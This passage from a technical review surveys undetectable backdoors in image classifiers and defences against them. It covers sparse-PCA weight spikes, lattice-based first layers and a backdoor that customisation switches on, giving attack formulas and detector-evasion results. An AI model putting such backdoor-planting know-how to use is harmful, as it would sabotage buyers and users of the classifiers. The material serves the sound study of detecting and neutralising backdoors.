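For some years it was unclear how hard the Fourier backdoor would be to build. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built it in September using two ordinary Python numerical libraries (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026). Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, a key with 10 non-zero entries and 1,200 random features. The backdoored network classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean one.

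At first the key flipped only 86.9% of predictions, because their program used a loose tolerance for how close ⟨gᵢ, key⟩ must be to a whole number plus ½, and the small errors added up over 1,200 features. With a tighter tolerance, the key flipped 99.8% or 99.9% of predictions, depending on how they drew the random features.

Collins and colleagues ran six statistical comparisons of the weights and outputs, and none found a significant difference from a clean network. They also ran the tests on two clean networks and again found no difference. This second result shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not that they would detect a real backdoor. Collins and colleagues say that success at these sizes is no evidence of cryptographic hardness. Even a colour photo of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, far more than their inputs. They add that a buyer who keeps its inputs might notice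 the same offset recurring in many unrelated ones, even if the weights reveal nothing.

In one control experiment, Collins and colleagues added a random fake key, which flipped 48.9% of predictions. They take this near-chance rate as a sign that the backdoor responds only to the real key. The result also shows a weakness, because an outsider without the key can flip about half the predictions at the first attempt. If attempts with different fake keys are independent, five of them would flip a given prediction at least once about 97% of the time.

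Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor by its *strength*, which is the best result an efficient outsider can achieve without the key divided by the result the key gives, where smaller results are better. The key gives its owner an advantage only if the strength is above 1. For the Fourier backdoor it is below 1, because an efficient outsider can find stronger adversarial examples than the key produces, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. So although the backdoor is undetectable, it adds little danger.

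### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) extends white-box undetectability to larger networks using *indistinguishability obfuscation*. This technique rewrites a program to hide which version of it was the original. If two equally long programs always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them was rewritten. The provider converts the network into a circuit of simple logical operations, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network.

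Bogdanov and colleagues object that obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and that the clean networks in the proof have to contain obfuscated circuits too. An ordinary classifier has no such circuits, so a buyer could refuse any network that contains one, even without knowing whether the network has a backdoor.

### A backdoor for ordinary image classifiers

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues applied the sparse PCA idea to ordinary image classifiers. These usually consist of an *encoder*, which turns the image into a list of features, and one or more *fully connected* layers, which turn the features into scores. The attacker starts with an honestly trained classifier and changes only the fully connected layers.

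The attacker looks for a faint overlay that pushes the features along a secret sparse direction s, changing each colour value by at most 24 of 255 levels. It also changes the weights w leading into some of the neurons:

backdoored weights = w + η + ξ · s

Here η is random noise in every entry, and ξ is a single random number for each neuron. The features of an ordinary photo are nearly at right angles to s, so the last term has little effect on them. When the overlay is present, neurons with a large positive ξ respond strongly and pass the signal on to the next layer. In the final layer, the attacker gives the largest ξ to the target label.

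The reference networks have the weights w + η, so they differ from the backdoored ones only by the spike ξ · s. To prove that this difference is hard to detect, Choudhary and colleagues take the points of a sparse PCA puzzle, scale them to the size of the noise and add them to the original weights w. The result is a reference network if the points are pure noise and a backdoored one if they contain a spike. An inspector that could tell the networks apart would therefore solve the puzzle. This holds even if the inspector has w, because subtracting it leaves only the scaled points of the puzzle.

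They tested three architectures on small photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). A vision transformer divides the image into patches and works out how they relate to each other. The other two types, ConvNet and ResNet-18, scan the image with small filters. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate |
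|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
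| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack works best on the vision transformer, which loses at most 1.4 points of accuracy, while the other two models lose between 5.9 and 9.1. On traffic signs, the success rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points, so a provider could make several versions and sell the best.

The existing detectors' mean advantage of 0.12 is the average of 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. Each detector's figure is itself an average over nine configurations, each with ten pairs of networks. Because the calculation ignores the sign of the difference, even random alarms score above zero. A detector that flagged 30% of networks at random would average about 0.16, so Neural Cleanse's result is no better than chance. UNICORN reached 0.50 in two configurations but had little or no success in most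 of the others.

A simple accuracy test might have done better than any of them. The noise in the reference networks changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, mean accuracy was 86.8% for the reference networks (standard deviation 0.6 points) and 78.3% for the backdoored ones (standard deviation 4.3). If both follow a bell curve, an inspector that flagged every network below 85% would flag about 94% of the backdoored networks and almost none of the others, an advantage of about 0.94. The theorem is about ever wider layers, so this doesn't disprove it, but the theorem gives little assurance to an attacker using networks of this size. A real buyer usually can't run this test, because they don't know how accurate the honest version would have been.

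### Are networks with added noise a fair comparison?

Trained weights don't follow any known distribution, so Choudhary and colleagues had to construct their reference distribution by adding noise to an honest network. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that these weights don't occur naturally, because honest training produces w without the added noise η. The proof shows that w + η + ξ · s is hard to distinguish from w + η, but not that it is hard to distinguish from w.

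Choudhary and colleagues defend their choice by pointing to their definition, which counts a network as clean if it gives the same labels as a clean one. If the noise doesn't change any label, a sound detector has to pass the network with noise, but then it can't reliably flag the backdoored version. The argument needs only one family of clean networks that defeats every detector, whether or not anyone would normally produce such networks.

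The mathematical argument that the noise leaves labels unchanged applies to images for which the original classifier scores one label clearly above the others. In the experiments, the original and the version with noise gave the same label to between 97.17% and 99.97% of test images, depending on the configuration. The trigger worked about equally often on both versions, so there is no sign that noise alone creates a backdoor.

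The defence is convincing if the inspector has to be fair to every clean network, as a regulator may have to be when it publicly accuses a provider of sabotage. A buyer has no such duty and could refuse every network that seems to contain added noise, whether or not there is a spike under it. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the buyer isn't trying to tell networks with a spike from those without one. The buyer would wrongly reject some clean networks, but only a few if honest firms rarely add such noise.

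The buyer would still need a way to recognise the noise. If the provider started from a public network, subtracting the original weights would expose it. Otherwise, the buyer could check whether some neurons have more random-looking weights than others in the same layer, since the attack changes only some neurons in the hidden layers. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test whether an inspector could tell their backdoored networks from the originals by reading the weights this way. They suggest that a detector's advantage against the networks with noise carries over to the originals because the labels are nearly the same, but that doesn't follow for a detector that examines the weights.

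A provider could respond by adding noise to all its products and giving an innocent reason, such as protection against copying. A buyer with several suppliers could then buy from another one. If every supplier added noise, a buyer who refused such networks would have no classifier, and the theorem would apply to the networks actually on sale.

### Using a direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues tried to avoid using an artificial reference. Any classifier that can tell ships from trucks must have a direction in its features that separates them. Their attack finds this direction, keeps only its largest entries to make it sparse, and stretches the weights of a layer near the end along it. They then look for a change to an image that moves its features in that direction, so that the network labels a ship as a truck. The attack does not change the network's architecture.

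Eggen and colleagues conjecture that this backdoor is undetectable but have no proof. The inspector has one set of weights and must decide whether it came from honest training with or without the stretch, without knowing the distribution of weights that either produces. Trained networks also have many strong directions already, which could hide one more. But the direction in this attack isn't random, and they accept that an inspector could estimate it, which removes the secrecy that makes sparse PCA hard. They also assume that the inspector can't train clean networks for comparison, and they don't know how small the stretch must be.

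They tested 16 pairs of source and target classes and describe the loss of clean accuracy as negligible. These are some of the results:

| Network and images | Change of label | Trigger works on clean network | Trigger works on backdoored network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, blood cells | basophil to eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
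| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | deer to horse | 64% | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, tissue | background to debris | 53% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Vision transformer, tissue | fat to background | 96% | 100% | 94% | 94% |

The blood-cell results support the claim well, because the backdoor greatly raises the success rate without changing the rounded accuracy, but some other results don't. Accuracy fell by three points or more in 7 of the 16 cases, and by nine in one. In 9 cases, the trigger already fooled the clean network more than half the time. For cars and trucks, the backdoor raised the success rate by only four points, less than the measurement uncertainty. In that case the trigger is essentially an ordinary adversarial example, and an outsider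 with the weights could have found one without the provider's help.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. That is weak evidence for the conjecture, because Neural Cleanse isn't designed to find triggers that work on only one source class.

### Backdoors that unlimited computing power can't reveal

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger form of undetectability for a different kind of backdoor. Their backdoor is *statistically undetectable*, which means that even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The proof applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

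- The first layer multiplies the image by a table A of random bell-curve numbers, which turns n input numbers into a much smaller number m. Training never changes this table.
- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. They never bring two clearly different lists of numbers very close together, or move two similar lists very far apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

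An honest provider draws A at random. A dishonest one first chooses a secret pattern z, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. It follows that

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the image x and the altered image x + z look almost the same to the rest of the network and get nearly the same output.

This is hard to detect because tables from honest providers have such patterns too. There are 2ⁿ patterns of +1 and −1, so a few almost certainly give a result close to zero by chance. Finding one in a given table appears infeasible, under assumptions related to the lattice problems behind CLWE. The dishonest provider knows one because it chose the pattern before it chose the table.

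Bogdanov and colleagues bound the *total variation distance* between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest advantage any inspector could have. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that

distance ≤ √(m/n)

strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)

where β is the distortion, a measure of how unevenly the remaining layers stretch distances. Here, strength compares how close two outputs an efficient outsider can get with how close the key brings them. A smaller m makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect, but the first layer then keeps less of the image.

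For a colour photo of 150,000 numbers and a first layer with 1,000 outputs, the distance is about 0.08 and the strength is about 10⁴¹ divided by β. The distortion β can be large, because LeakyReLU, a common activation function, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 and so can multiply β by 100 at every layer. If ten layers did this, the strength would still be about 10²¹.

An advantage of 0.08 isn't negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test comes close to that limit. The test adds up the squares of the numbers in A. The total tends to be slightly low in a backdoored table because the table has almost no spread along z. But an advantage of 0.08 means judging a single network correctly only 54% of the time, which isn't enough to justify accusing a provider.

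Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small version for pictures of clothing, with 784 inputs and 256 outputs from the first layer. For these sizes, the formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a strength below 0.02, so the theorem offers no useful guarantee. The demonstration still produced pairs of images with unusually similar outputs. In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the secret pattern gave results hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best result from three search methods. For these tests, they made Az smaller than the theorem allows. Unlimited computing power could then reveal the backdoor, though they think it plausible that no efficient test would.

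This backdoor gives the provider less control than the others. A normal backdoor makes the network treat two similar-looking images differently, while this one makes it treat two different images alike. If x is a photo of a gun, the altered photo x + z gets nearly the same output, so a network that recognised the gun before still does. The provider can't choose z to turn a picture of a teapot into a picture of a gun, because z is one fixed random-looking pattern for all images. It also can't make a stop sign produce the output for a speed-limit sign.

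Bogdanov and colleagues say that such pairs could cause missed detections or false alarms in sensitive systems. For example, a program that checks for altered pictures by comparing the outputs for two images might miss a change by z. They also suggest a legitimate use, in which the provider reveals the pattern to prove that it trained the network.

### Which classifiers do the results cover?

| Result | Networks treated as clean | Networks covered | An ordinary road-sign or photo classifier? |
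|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Honest output of the same training program | One hidden layer of random Fourier features or random ReLU neurons | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks containing obfuscated circuits | Networks built in that form | No |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Honestly trained weights with added noise | Classifiers that end in fully connected layers | Yes, if the buyer accepts networks with added noise as clean |
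| Eggen and colleagues | Honestly trained weights | ResNet-18 and vision transformers in the tests | Yes, but without a proof |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Honest output of the same training program | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer that preserve distances afterwards | No |

Random Fourier features are mainly useful for approximating slower statistical techniques. A modern image classifier instead learns its features through many layers of training, and the 2022 proofs don't cover that process.

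The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study are deep, but they output *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that describe an image, instead of labels. A classifier with ten labels reduces its features to ten scores at the end, which discards differences between images. This breaks the condition on distances, so the proof no longer guarantees that outsiders can't find matching pairs of their own. Most image classifiers also train their first layer, which the proof doesn't allow.

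The theorem of Choudhary and colleagues covers the kinds of classifier that companies use, including the vision transformer, because it places no conditions on the encoder. It excludes networks that don't end in fully connected layers, such as some that label every pixel of a street scene. Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof assumes ReLU neurons, while many newer networks use smoother functions. This assumption matters mainly for whether the trigger signal gets through the layers, since the comparison with sparse PCA involves only the weights.

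## Can a buyer make a suspect classifier safe without finding the backdoor?

A buyer that can't tell whether a classifier has a backdoor can still try to stop any backdoor from working. If the buyer has the weights, it can change them. If it can only query the classifier, it can alter each image before classification, infer an answer from the classifier's outputs on other inputs, or compare the classifier's outputs with those of another provider's classifier.

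### Fine-tuning and pruning

When the buyer fine-tunes the classifier on its own clean images, each step changes every weight w by

w → w − η · ∂(loss)/∂w

where η is a small step size. The loss no longer rewards the backdoor, so the buyer hopes that the weights behind it will drift.

To prune a network, the buyer runs clean images through it, records how strongly each neuron responds, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to fall. Neurons that respond only to a trigger, like the three groups in the BadNets road-sign network, should be among the first deleted.

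Pruning and fine-tuning each have a weakness that the other partly covers. Fine-tuning hardly changes neurons that are inactive on clean images, and an attacker who expects pruning can build the backdoor from neurons that clean images also activate. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg therefore pruned first and then fine-tuned. In their best cases, the attack success rate fell to 0% and clean accuracy fell by only 0.4%. Stronger attacks have since survived pruning alone and fine-tuning alone, including one by Hong and colleagues that edits the weights by hand.

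Success rates like these describe the trigger that the attacker planted. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, asked whether other triggers still work after a defence has disabled that one. They average a network's features over clean images and over triggered ones, and take the difference as the backdoor's direction d. In one network, moving the features of clean images along d raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%. They then look for a small change to each image that maximizes

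−(error in reaching the target label) + β · ⟨features, d⟩

where β sets how strongly the search favours the backdoor's direction.

Two defences were tested on small photos in ten classes, where random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. NAD fine-tunes the suspect network while pulling its internal responses towards those of a clean "teacher" network. BAN fine-tunes the suspect network to withstand disturbances to its neurons.

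| Type of trigger | Original trigger after BAN | New trigger after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | New trigger after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Slight warp | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

These results show that a classifier can be unsafe even when the original trigger rarely works. They are weaker evidence that the backdoor itself survived. Abad and colleagues don't report running the same search on networks that never had a backdoor, so some of the new triggers may be ordinary adversarial examples. Before any defence was applied, a standard search that ignored d already succeeded on at least 97% of images for three of the four attacks.

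Fine-tuning may not protect the buyer, even though the search needs the network's weights and the provider doesn't have the fine-tuned version. In another experiment, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned networks on triggered images with correct labels, and new triggers computed before the fine-tuning often still worked afterwards.

### A network that fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can rewrite any network so that fine-tuning has no effect on it. The provider makes three copies of the network and adds an output neuron that takes their majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can alter at most one vote, so the output stays the same. Small changes to the voting neuron's weights don't matter either, because three identical votes are never close to its threshold.

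The derivative of the output with respect to every weight is therefore zero for any images and any loss function, so gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. The new network is about three times as large as the old one and one layer deeper.

A buyer would notice this trick, because the loss wouldn't change during fine-tuning. The proof also relies on hard yes-or-no votes, so the buyer of an open copy could keep one of the three networks, replace its hard threshold with a smooth one, and train that network.

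The signature backdoor is harder to notice. On an image without a valid signature, the signature checker doesn't affect the classifier's output. If the checker ends in a suitable neuron, such as a ReLU, ordinary training images produce no gradient for its weights, so fine-tuning leaves it intact. The rest of the network still improves at the buyer's task, which makes the fine-tuning look successful. Pruning might work better, since it removes neurons that are inactive on every ordinary photo. But a provider could reverse the wiring so that the checker's last neuron is always active unless the image has a valid signature.

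Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can survive gradient descent too.

### A backdoor that customisation switches on

Some buyers customise a classifier without changing its weights. In *visual prompt learning*, the buyer learns a frame of coloured pixels to put around every image, which makes the network perform a new task. A *label map* gives the old outputs new meanings, so "goldfish" might now mean "prohibited".

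Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BadBone*, designed a backdoor for a provider that expects this. The provider first learns a frame itself, using images similar to the buyer's. It then holds the frame fixed and trains the weights to minimize

loss = γ · (error on framed images with the trigger) + β · (error on framed clean images) + α · (error on the original task)

In the first term, the attacker's label counts as the correct answer. The provider repeats both steps once, which took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor for a small network. The buyer later learns its own frame without interference, and the backdoor works with that one too.

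In a backdoored ResNet-50 that classified small photos into ten classes, a white square of 10 × 10 pixels produced the attacker's label 98.66% of the time, compared with 12.44% in an honest network. After customisation, the backdoored network also classified 91.04% of clean photos correctly, compared with 51.58% for the honest one, because the attacker had trained the weights on similar photos. A buyer comparing the two would choose the backdoored one. The attack reduced accuracy on the original task from 76.15% to 72.03%, which a buyer could check if they knew which public network the provider started from.

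Yang and colleagues say that the trigger does nothing until the buyer adds a frame. As evidence, they report error rates on triggered images for the original task, but these are puzzling because they are exactly the same for the clean and backdoored versions of each of three networks. For ResNet-50, both rates are 24.16%, although the backdoored version gets about 28% wrong even without the trigger. This measurement should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

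Scanning a classifier again after customisation may not help. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on customised classifiers, in which the backdoor was already active, and Neural Cleanse still judged all six clean. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes detectors' clean results to the backdoor being dormant before customisation, which would not explain these results. The article also reports that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

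Changing the weights gave mixed results. After NAD, the trigger still worked 99.10% of the time on ResNet-50, and clean accuracy fell to 81.72%. A pruning method called CLP removed the backdoor from a smaller network, ResNet-18, but accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10%. An honest ResNet-18 customised in the same way scored 54.10%, so the buyer lost little beyond the accuracy the attacker had added, though Yang and colleagues count the CLP result as a failure.

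The provider needs a rough idea of the buyer's task. When Yang and colleagues prepared the attack with a different collection of similar photos, the trigger worked 97.64% of the time. When they used faces instead, it worked 79.26% of the time, but the customised classifier got only 11.50% of clean photos right, which a buyer would notice. The attack also assumes that the buyer uses the provider's label map. Yang and colleagues concede that it may work less well with a different map, so choosing its own is an easy precaution for a buyer.

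### Adding noise to every image

*Randomised smoothing* adds noise to the classifier's input without changing the classifier itself. The buyer makes many copies of an image x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the classifier on the copies, and takes the most common label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

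Suppose the classifier gives label A to at least a share pA of the noisy copies, and no other label to more than a share pB. If someone changes the image by an amount of size r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by r and still overlaps the old cloud. However the classifier divides up the space of images, A's share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

and any other label's share is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ)

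where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A stays in the lead as long as the first expression is larger than the second, which is true for every r below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. Their proof doesn't assume honest training, so it also holds for a backdoored classifier. But it requires the classifier to stay fixed, and a provider's server can change its behaviour between queries.

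With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −2.33, so R ≈ 0.58. The table compares this R with the sizes of several triggers.

| Change to the image | Size | Below 0.58? |
|---|---|---|
| 512-bit signature: 513 numbers, each changed by 1 of 255 levels | 0.09 | Yes |
| Every number in a 224 × 224 colour photo changed by 1 level | 1.5 | No |
| Every number in a 32 × 32 colour photo changed by 24 levels | 5.2 | No |
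| A 10 × 10 pixel sticker that changes three colour channels by 1 | 17.3 | No |

Smoothing therefore works against the signature backdoor, which no query test can find. The noise scrambles the signature in almost every copy. But a trigger that is hard to see can still be too large for the certificate, because many tiny changes add up. The third row shows the largest overlay that Choudhary and colleagues allow in their backdoor for ordinary image classifiers.

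A visible sticker is about 30 times too large for the guarantee to cover. To cover it with the same pA and pB, the buyer would need σ ≈ 7.4. Noise that strong, more than seven times the difference between black and white, would completely hide the road sign.

Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a provider that knows σ can use an error-correcting code to make the signature survive the noise, if the trigger changes the image by much more than the noise is designed to cover. They also prove a version of the smoothing result for classifiers that output a score between −1 and 1. For any network, the smoothed scores of two images a distance r apart differ by at most (e√2/σ) · r. Smoothing increases the average error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of inputs and L measures how quickly the true score can change from one image to the next. The second bound depends on assumptions about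 the task, but buyers can use their own test images to measure the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

The certificate guarantees a stable label, which may still be wrong. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a provider can corrupt the classifier's answers for a chosen input and all inputs close to it. If the provider has done this for one person's face, the classifier will give the same wrong name for all the noisy copies.

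The certificate also takes a lot of computation, because the buyer has to estimate pA by classifying many noisy copies of each image. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the buyer can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives R ≈ 0.62 for σ = 0.25. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, R is still only 0.95. The noise lowers accuracy too. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label for 49% of photos against changes of size 0.5, using networks trained on noisy images. An ordinary supplied classifier would probably do worse unless the buyer fine-tuned it on noisy images or used another program to remove the noise first.

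### Covering up part of the image

Other defences are designed for stickers. They assume that a sticker covers one small area but can change the pixels there by any amount. *PatchCleanser* (2022), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, works with any classifier. The buyer chooses a set of masks, each blanking out part of the image, so that wherever a sticker up to a given size appears, at least one mask covers it completely.

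1. The buyer classifies the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, that label is the answer.
2. If some masks give a minority label, the buyer adds every possible second mask to each of them. If one of these masks keeps its label under all the second masks, that label is the answer.
3. If none does, the majority label from the first step is the answer.

If the classifier would label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no sticker of the permitted size can change the final answer. One mask hides the sticker, so under that mask the classifier receives the same input as it would without the sticker and gives the correct label. If all the masks agree, their shared label is therefore correct. If another mask gives a wrong minority label, one of the second masks hides the sticker and restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails the second step. If the mask that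 hides the sticker is in the minority, its correct label passes the second step.

This proof also holds for a malicious classifier, as long as the classifier does not change. On ImageNet, the method classified 83.9% of clean photos correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. That limit is realistic, since a standard Post-it note covers about 1% of a tightly cropped American stop sign. However, the ImageNet results are for general photos, not road signs.

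The accomplice can look for scenes among the 38% without a certificate, or use a trigger that breaks the assumption, such as two stickers or a colour filter. A provider that knows the buyer's size limit can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger.

### Removal without detection

Smoothing and masking query the classifier near the image in question, where a provider may have corrupted the answers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* instead uses random inputs that the attacker can't choose. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P should add numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and computes

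(x + u) + (y − u)

using P for all three operations. The user never asks P directly for x + y, so an error planted there does no harm. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, and the user repeats the calculation with new values of u and takes the most common result.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to machine learning for three kinds of task, without trying to find out whether the model has a backdoor.

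In a nearly linear task, the correct output is close to a weighted sum of the n numbers in the input. To get the output for an input x*, the buyer chooses two random points on a straight line with x*, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two answers to x*. The buyer repeats this and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the buyer needs no labelled examples. But to guarantee an error below δ at x*, the model's error on most inputs must be below δ/(20n), which is one three-millionth of δ for a photo of 150,000 numbers. If the true labels contain only harmless random noise, a refined version that does need labelled examples reduces the factor by which the error grows from about n to about n^(9/10). Ignoring constants, this reduces the factor for the same photo from 150,000 to about 46,000.

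If the task is **nearly polynomial**, the buyer uses the same method but fits a curve through d + 1 points, where d is the degree of the polynomial. The error can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, where n is the number of inputs. With d = 2 and n = 150,000, that factor is around 4 × 10¹¹, ignoring constants.

In **Fourier-heavy tasks**, the inputs are bits, and the correct label is close to a weighted sum of *parities*, each of which depends on whether the number of 1s in some group of bits is odd or even. Every weight must be zero or at least τ in size. Shallow decision trees are an example. The buyer queries the model to find out which parities matter, estimates their weights from its own labelled examples, and replaces the model with the result. The replacement is practically the same whichever accurate model the provider supplied, so the backdoor is gone. For labels with two values,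 the original model's error rate must be at most (τ/12)². For a decision tree that asks three questions, τ can be ¼, so the model must be right on 99.96% of inputs.

Road-image classification falls far short of all three conditions. The guarantees require uniformly distributed inputs, and a uniformly random image looks like television static. The method would use the classifier's answers on static, and high accuracy on road photos gives no information about those answers. No simple, low-degree formula is known for recognizing a stop sign from pixel values. A classifier with 96% accuracy would also fail the accuracy conditions.

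Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method of this type can work for every task. If the correct labels follow no pattern, querying the model is no more useful than collecting labelled examples, so cleaning it takes as much work as training a new one. They leave open whether broader families of real-world data have enough structure for such a method to work.

### Asking a second provider

A buyer can also run classifiers from two independent firms and accept a label only when both classifiers agree on it. A trigger known to one provider should then cause a disagreement, because the other provider's classifier still labels the image correctly. With three classifiers, the buyer can use a majority vote to tolerate one dishonest provider, as long as the other two classifiers are right.

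Honest classifiers also disagree. If two classifiers are each 96% accurate and make independent mistakes, exactly one of them is wrong on 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 ≈ 7.7% of images. The buyer needs a fallback for disagreements, such as a human moderator for the photo app or another sensor in the car. An accomplice can overload or exploit the fallback by deliberately triggering disagreements. A more capable accomplice could combine the first provider's trigger with an adversarial example against the second classifier.

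The comparison fails if the two classifiers have the same backdoor, which can happen without the providers conspiring. Both may have trained on the same public dataset, and Feng and colleagues needed to alter only 0.01% of such a dataset to plant a backdoor. Both may also have started from the same public network. Yang and colleagues customised one backdoored network with two visual prompts, a frame and a fixed patch, and the trigger worked about 97% of the time with each. Two firms that each customised that network for the same task could sell classifiers that give the same wrong label when the trigger is present.

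A buyer should therefore ask each provider which datasets and base networks it used. The buyer can also count the test images that two classifiers both get wrong. If two classifiers are each 96% accurate and their errors are independent, both would be wrong on about 16 of 10,000 images. A much larger number suggests a common origin, but unrelated classifiers also tend to fail on the same blurred or unusual photos, so a high count is only a reason to ask more questions.

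### What the defences cost

| Defence | Access needed | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and pruning | Open copy and clean images | One short training run | 0.4% lost in the best cases of *Fine-Pruning*; 9 points lost with NAD on ResNet-50 in *BadBone* |
| Randomised smoothing | Queries to a fixed copy | About 1,000 runs per image for R ≈ 0.6 | 49% of ImageNet photos certified at size 0.5 |
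| Masking | Queries to a fixed copy | With 36 masks, 36 runs per image, plus up to 36 for each minority mask | 83.9% on clean ImageNet photos; 62.1% certified |
| Removal without detection | Queries, and labelled examples for some tasks | Few queries for linear tasks; more for Fourier-heavy ones | No guarantee for photos |
| Second provider | Queries to both classifiers | Twice the runs, and a second licence | Up to 8% of images go to the fallback if both are 96% accurate |

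Which of these a product can use depends on how much time it has to classify each image. A car that classifies 30 frames a second would have to run the classifier 30,000 times a second for smoothing with 1,000 copies of each frame, and at least 1,080 times a second for masking. An app for selling second-hand goods can take a few seconds to check a seller's photo.

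## What can a buyer verify when the classifier runs on the provider's servers?

Smoothing and masking need only queries, but their guarantees hold only if the same classifier answers every query. A provider that hosts the classifier controls how each query is handled, so the buyer first has to find out what is running on the server.

### What hosting adds to the provider's power

A licensed copy computes a fixed function, in which the label depends only on the image. A hosted classifier's answer can depend on much more:

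label = F(image, customer, time, all earlier queries)

The provider can replace the classifier after the acceptance test, give different customers different answers, or wait to attack until it infers from its records that a customer has finished testing. It can also alter individual answers without changing the weights, for example by keeping a list of image fingerprints with a wrong label for each. The accomplice may not need a trigger in the image, because the time of the upload could serve as the signal.

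*Server-Based Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who adjusts a trained model on a server until it misclassifies a few chosen items. A penalty on changes to the weights keeps the rest of the model's behaviour close to the original. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the attack had no significant effect on overall accuracy. An investigator might find the altered model on the server, but a provider that alters individual answers instead leaves no altered model to find.

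Because the function isn't fixed, passing an acceptance test gives no assurance about later answers, and smoothing can fail completely. If the buyer sends 1,000 noisy copies of a photo of a gun, a server that logs queries can recognise them as copies of one photo and return "allowed" for all of them. With noise of σ = 0.25, the buyer would then calculate a certified radius of about 0.62 for the wrong label.

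### Repeated tests with known answers

The buyer's simplest remedy is to keep testing the classifier by mixing images with known labels into ordinary traffic and looking for wrong answers. Each test image has to be new, because the server could recognise a repeated one and return the answer it gave the first time.

These tests would catch a provider that switched to a much worse model, but smaller changes take many images to detect. Suppose the classifier is 96% accurate, and the provider starts sending a tenth of the queries to a cheaper model that is 90% accurate. Overall accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points. The buyer would need about 7,000 new labelled photos for an 80% chance of noticing the drop, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. Altering a single answer for one accomplice would not measurably change the accuracy.

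Honest providers also change their models. *Did the Model Change?* (2021), a study of commercial prediction services, found that accuracy on the same datasets could change substantially between April 2020 and April 2021.

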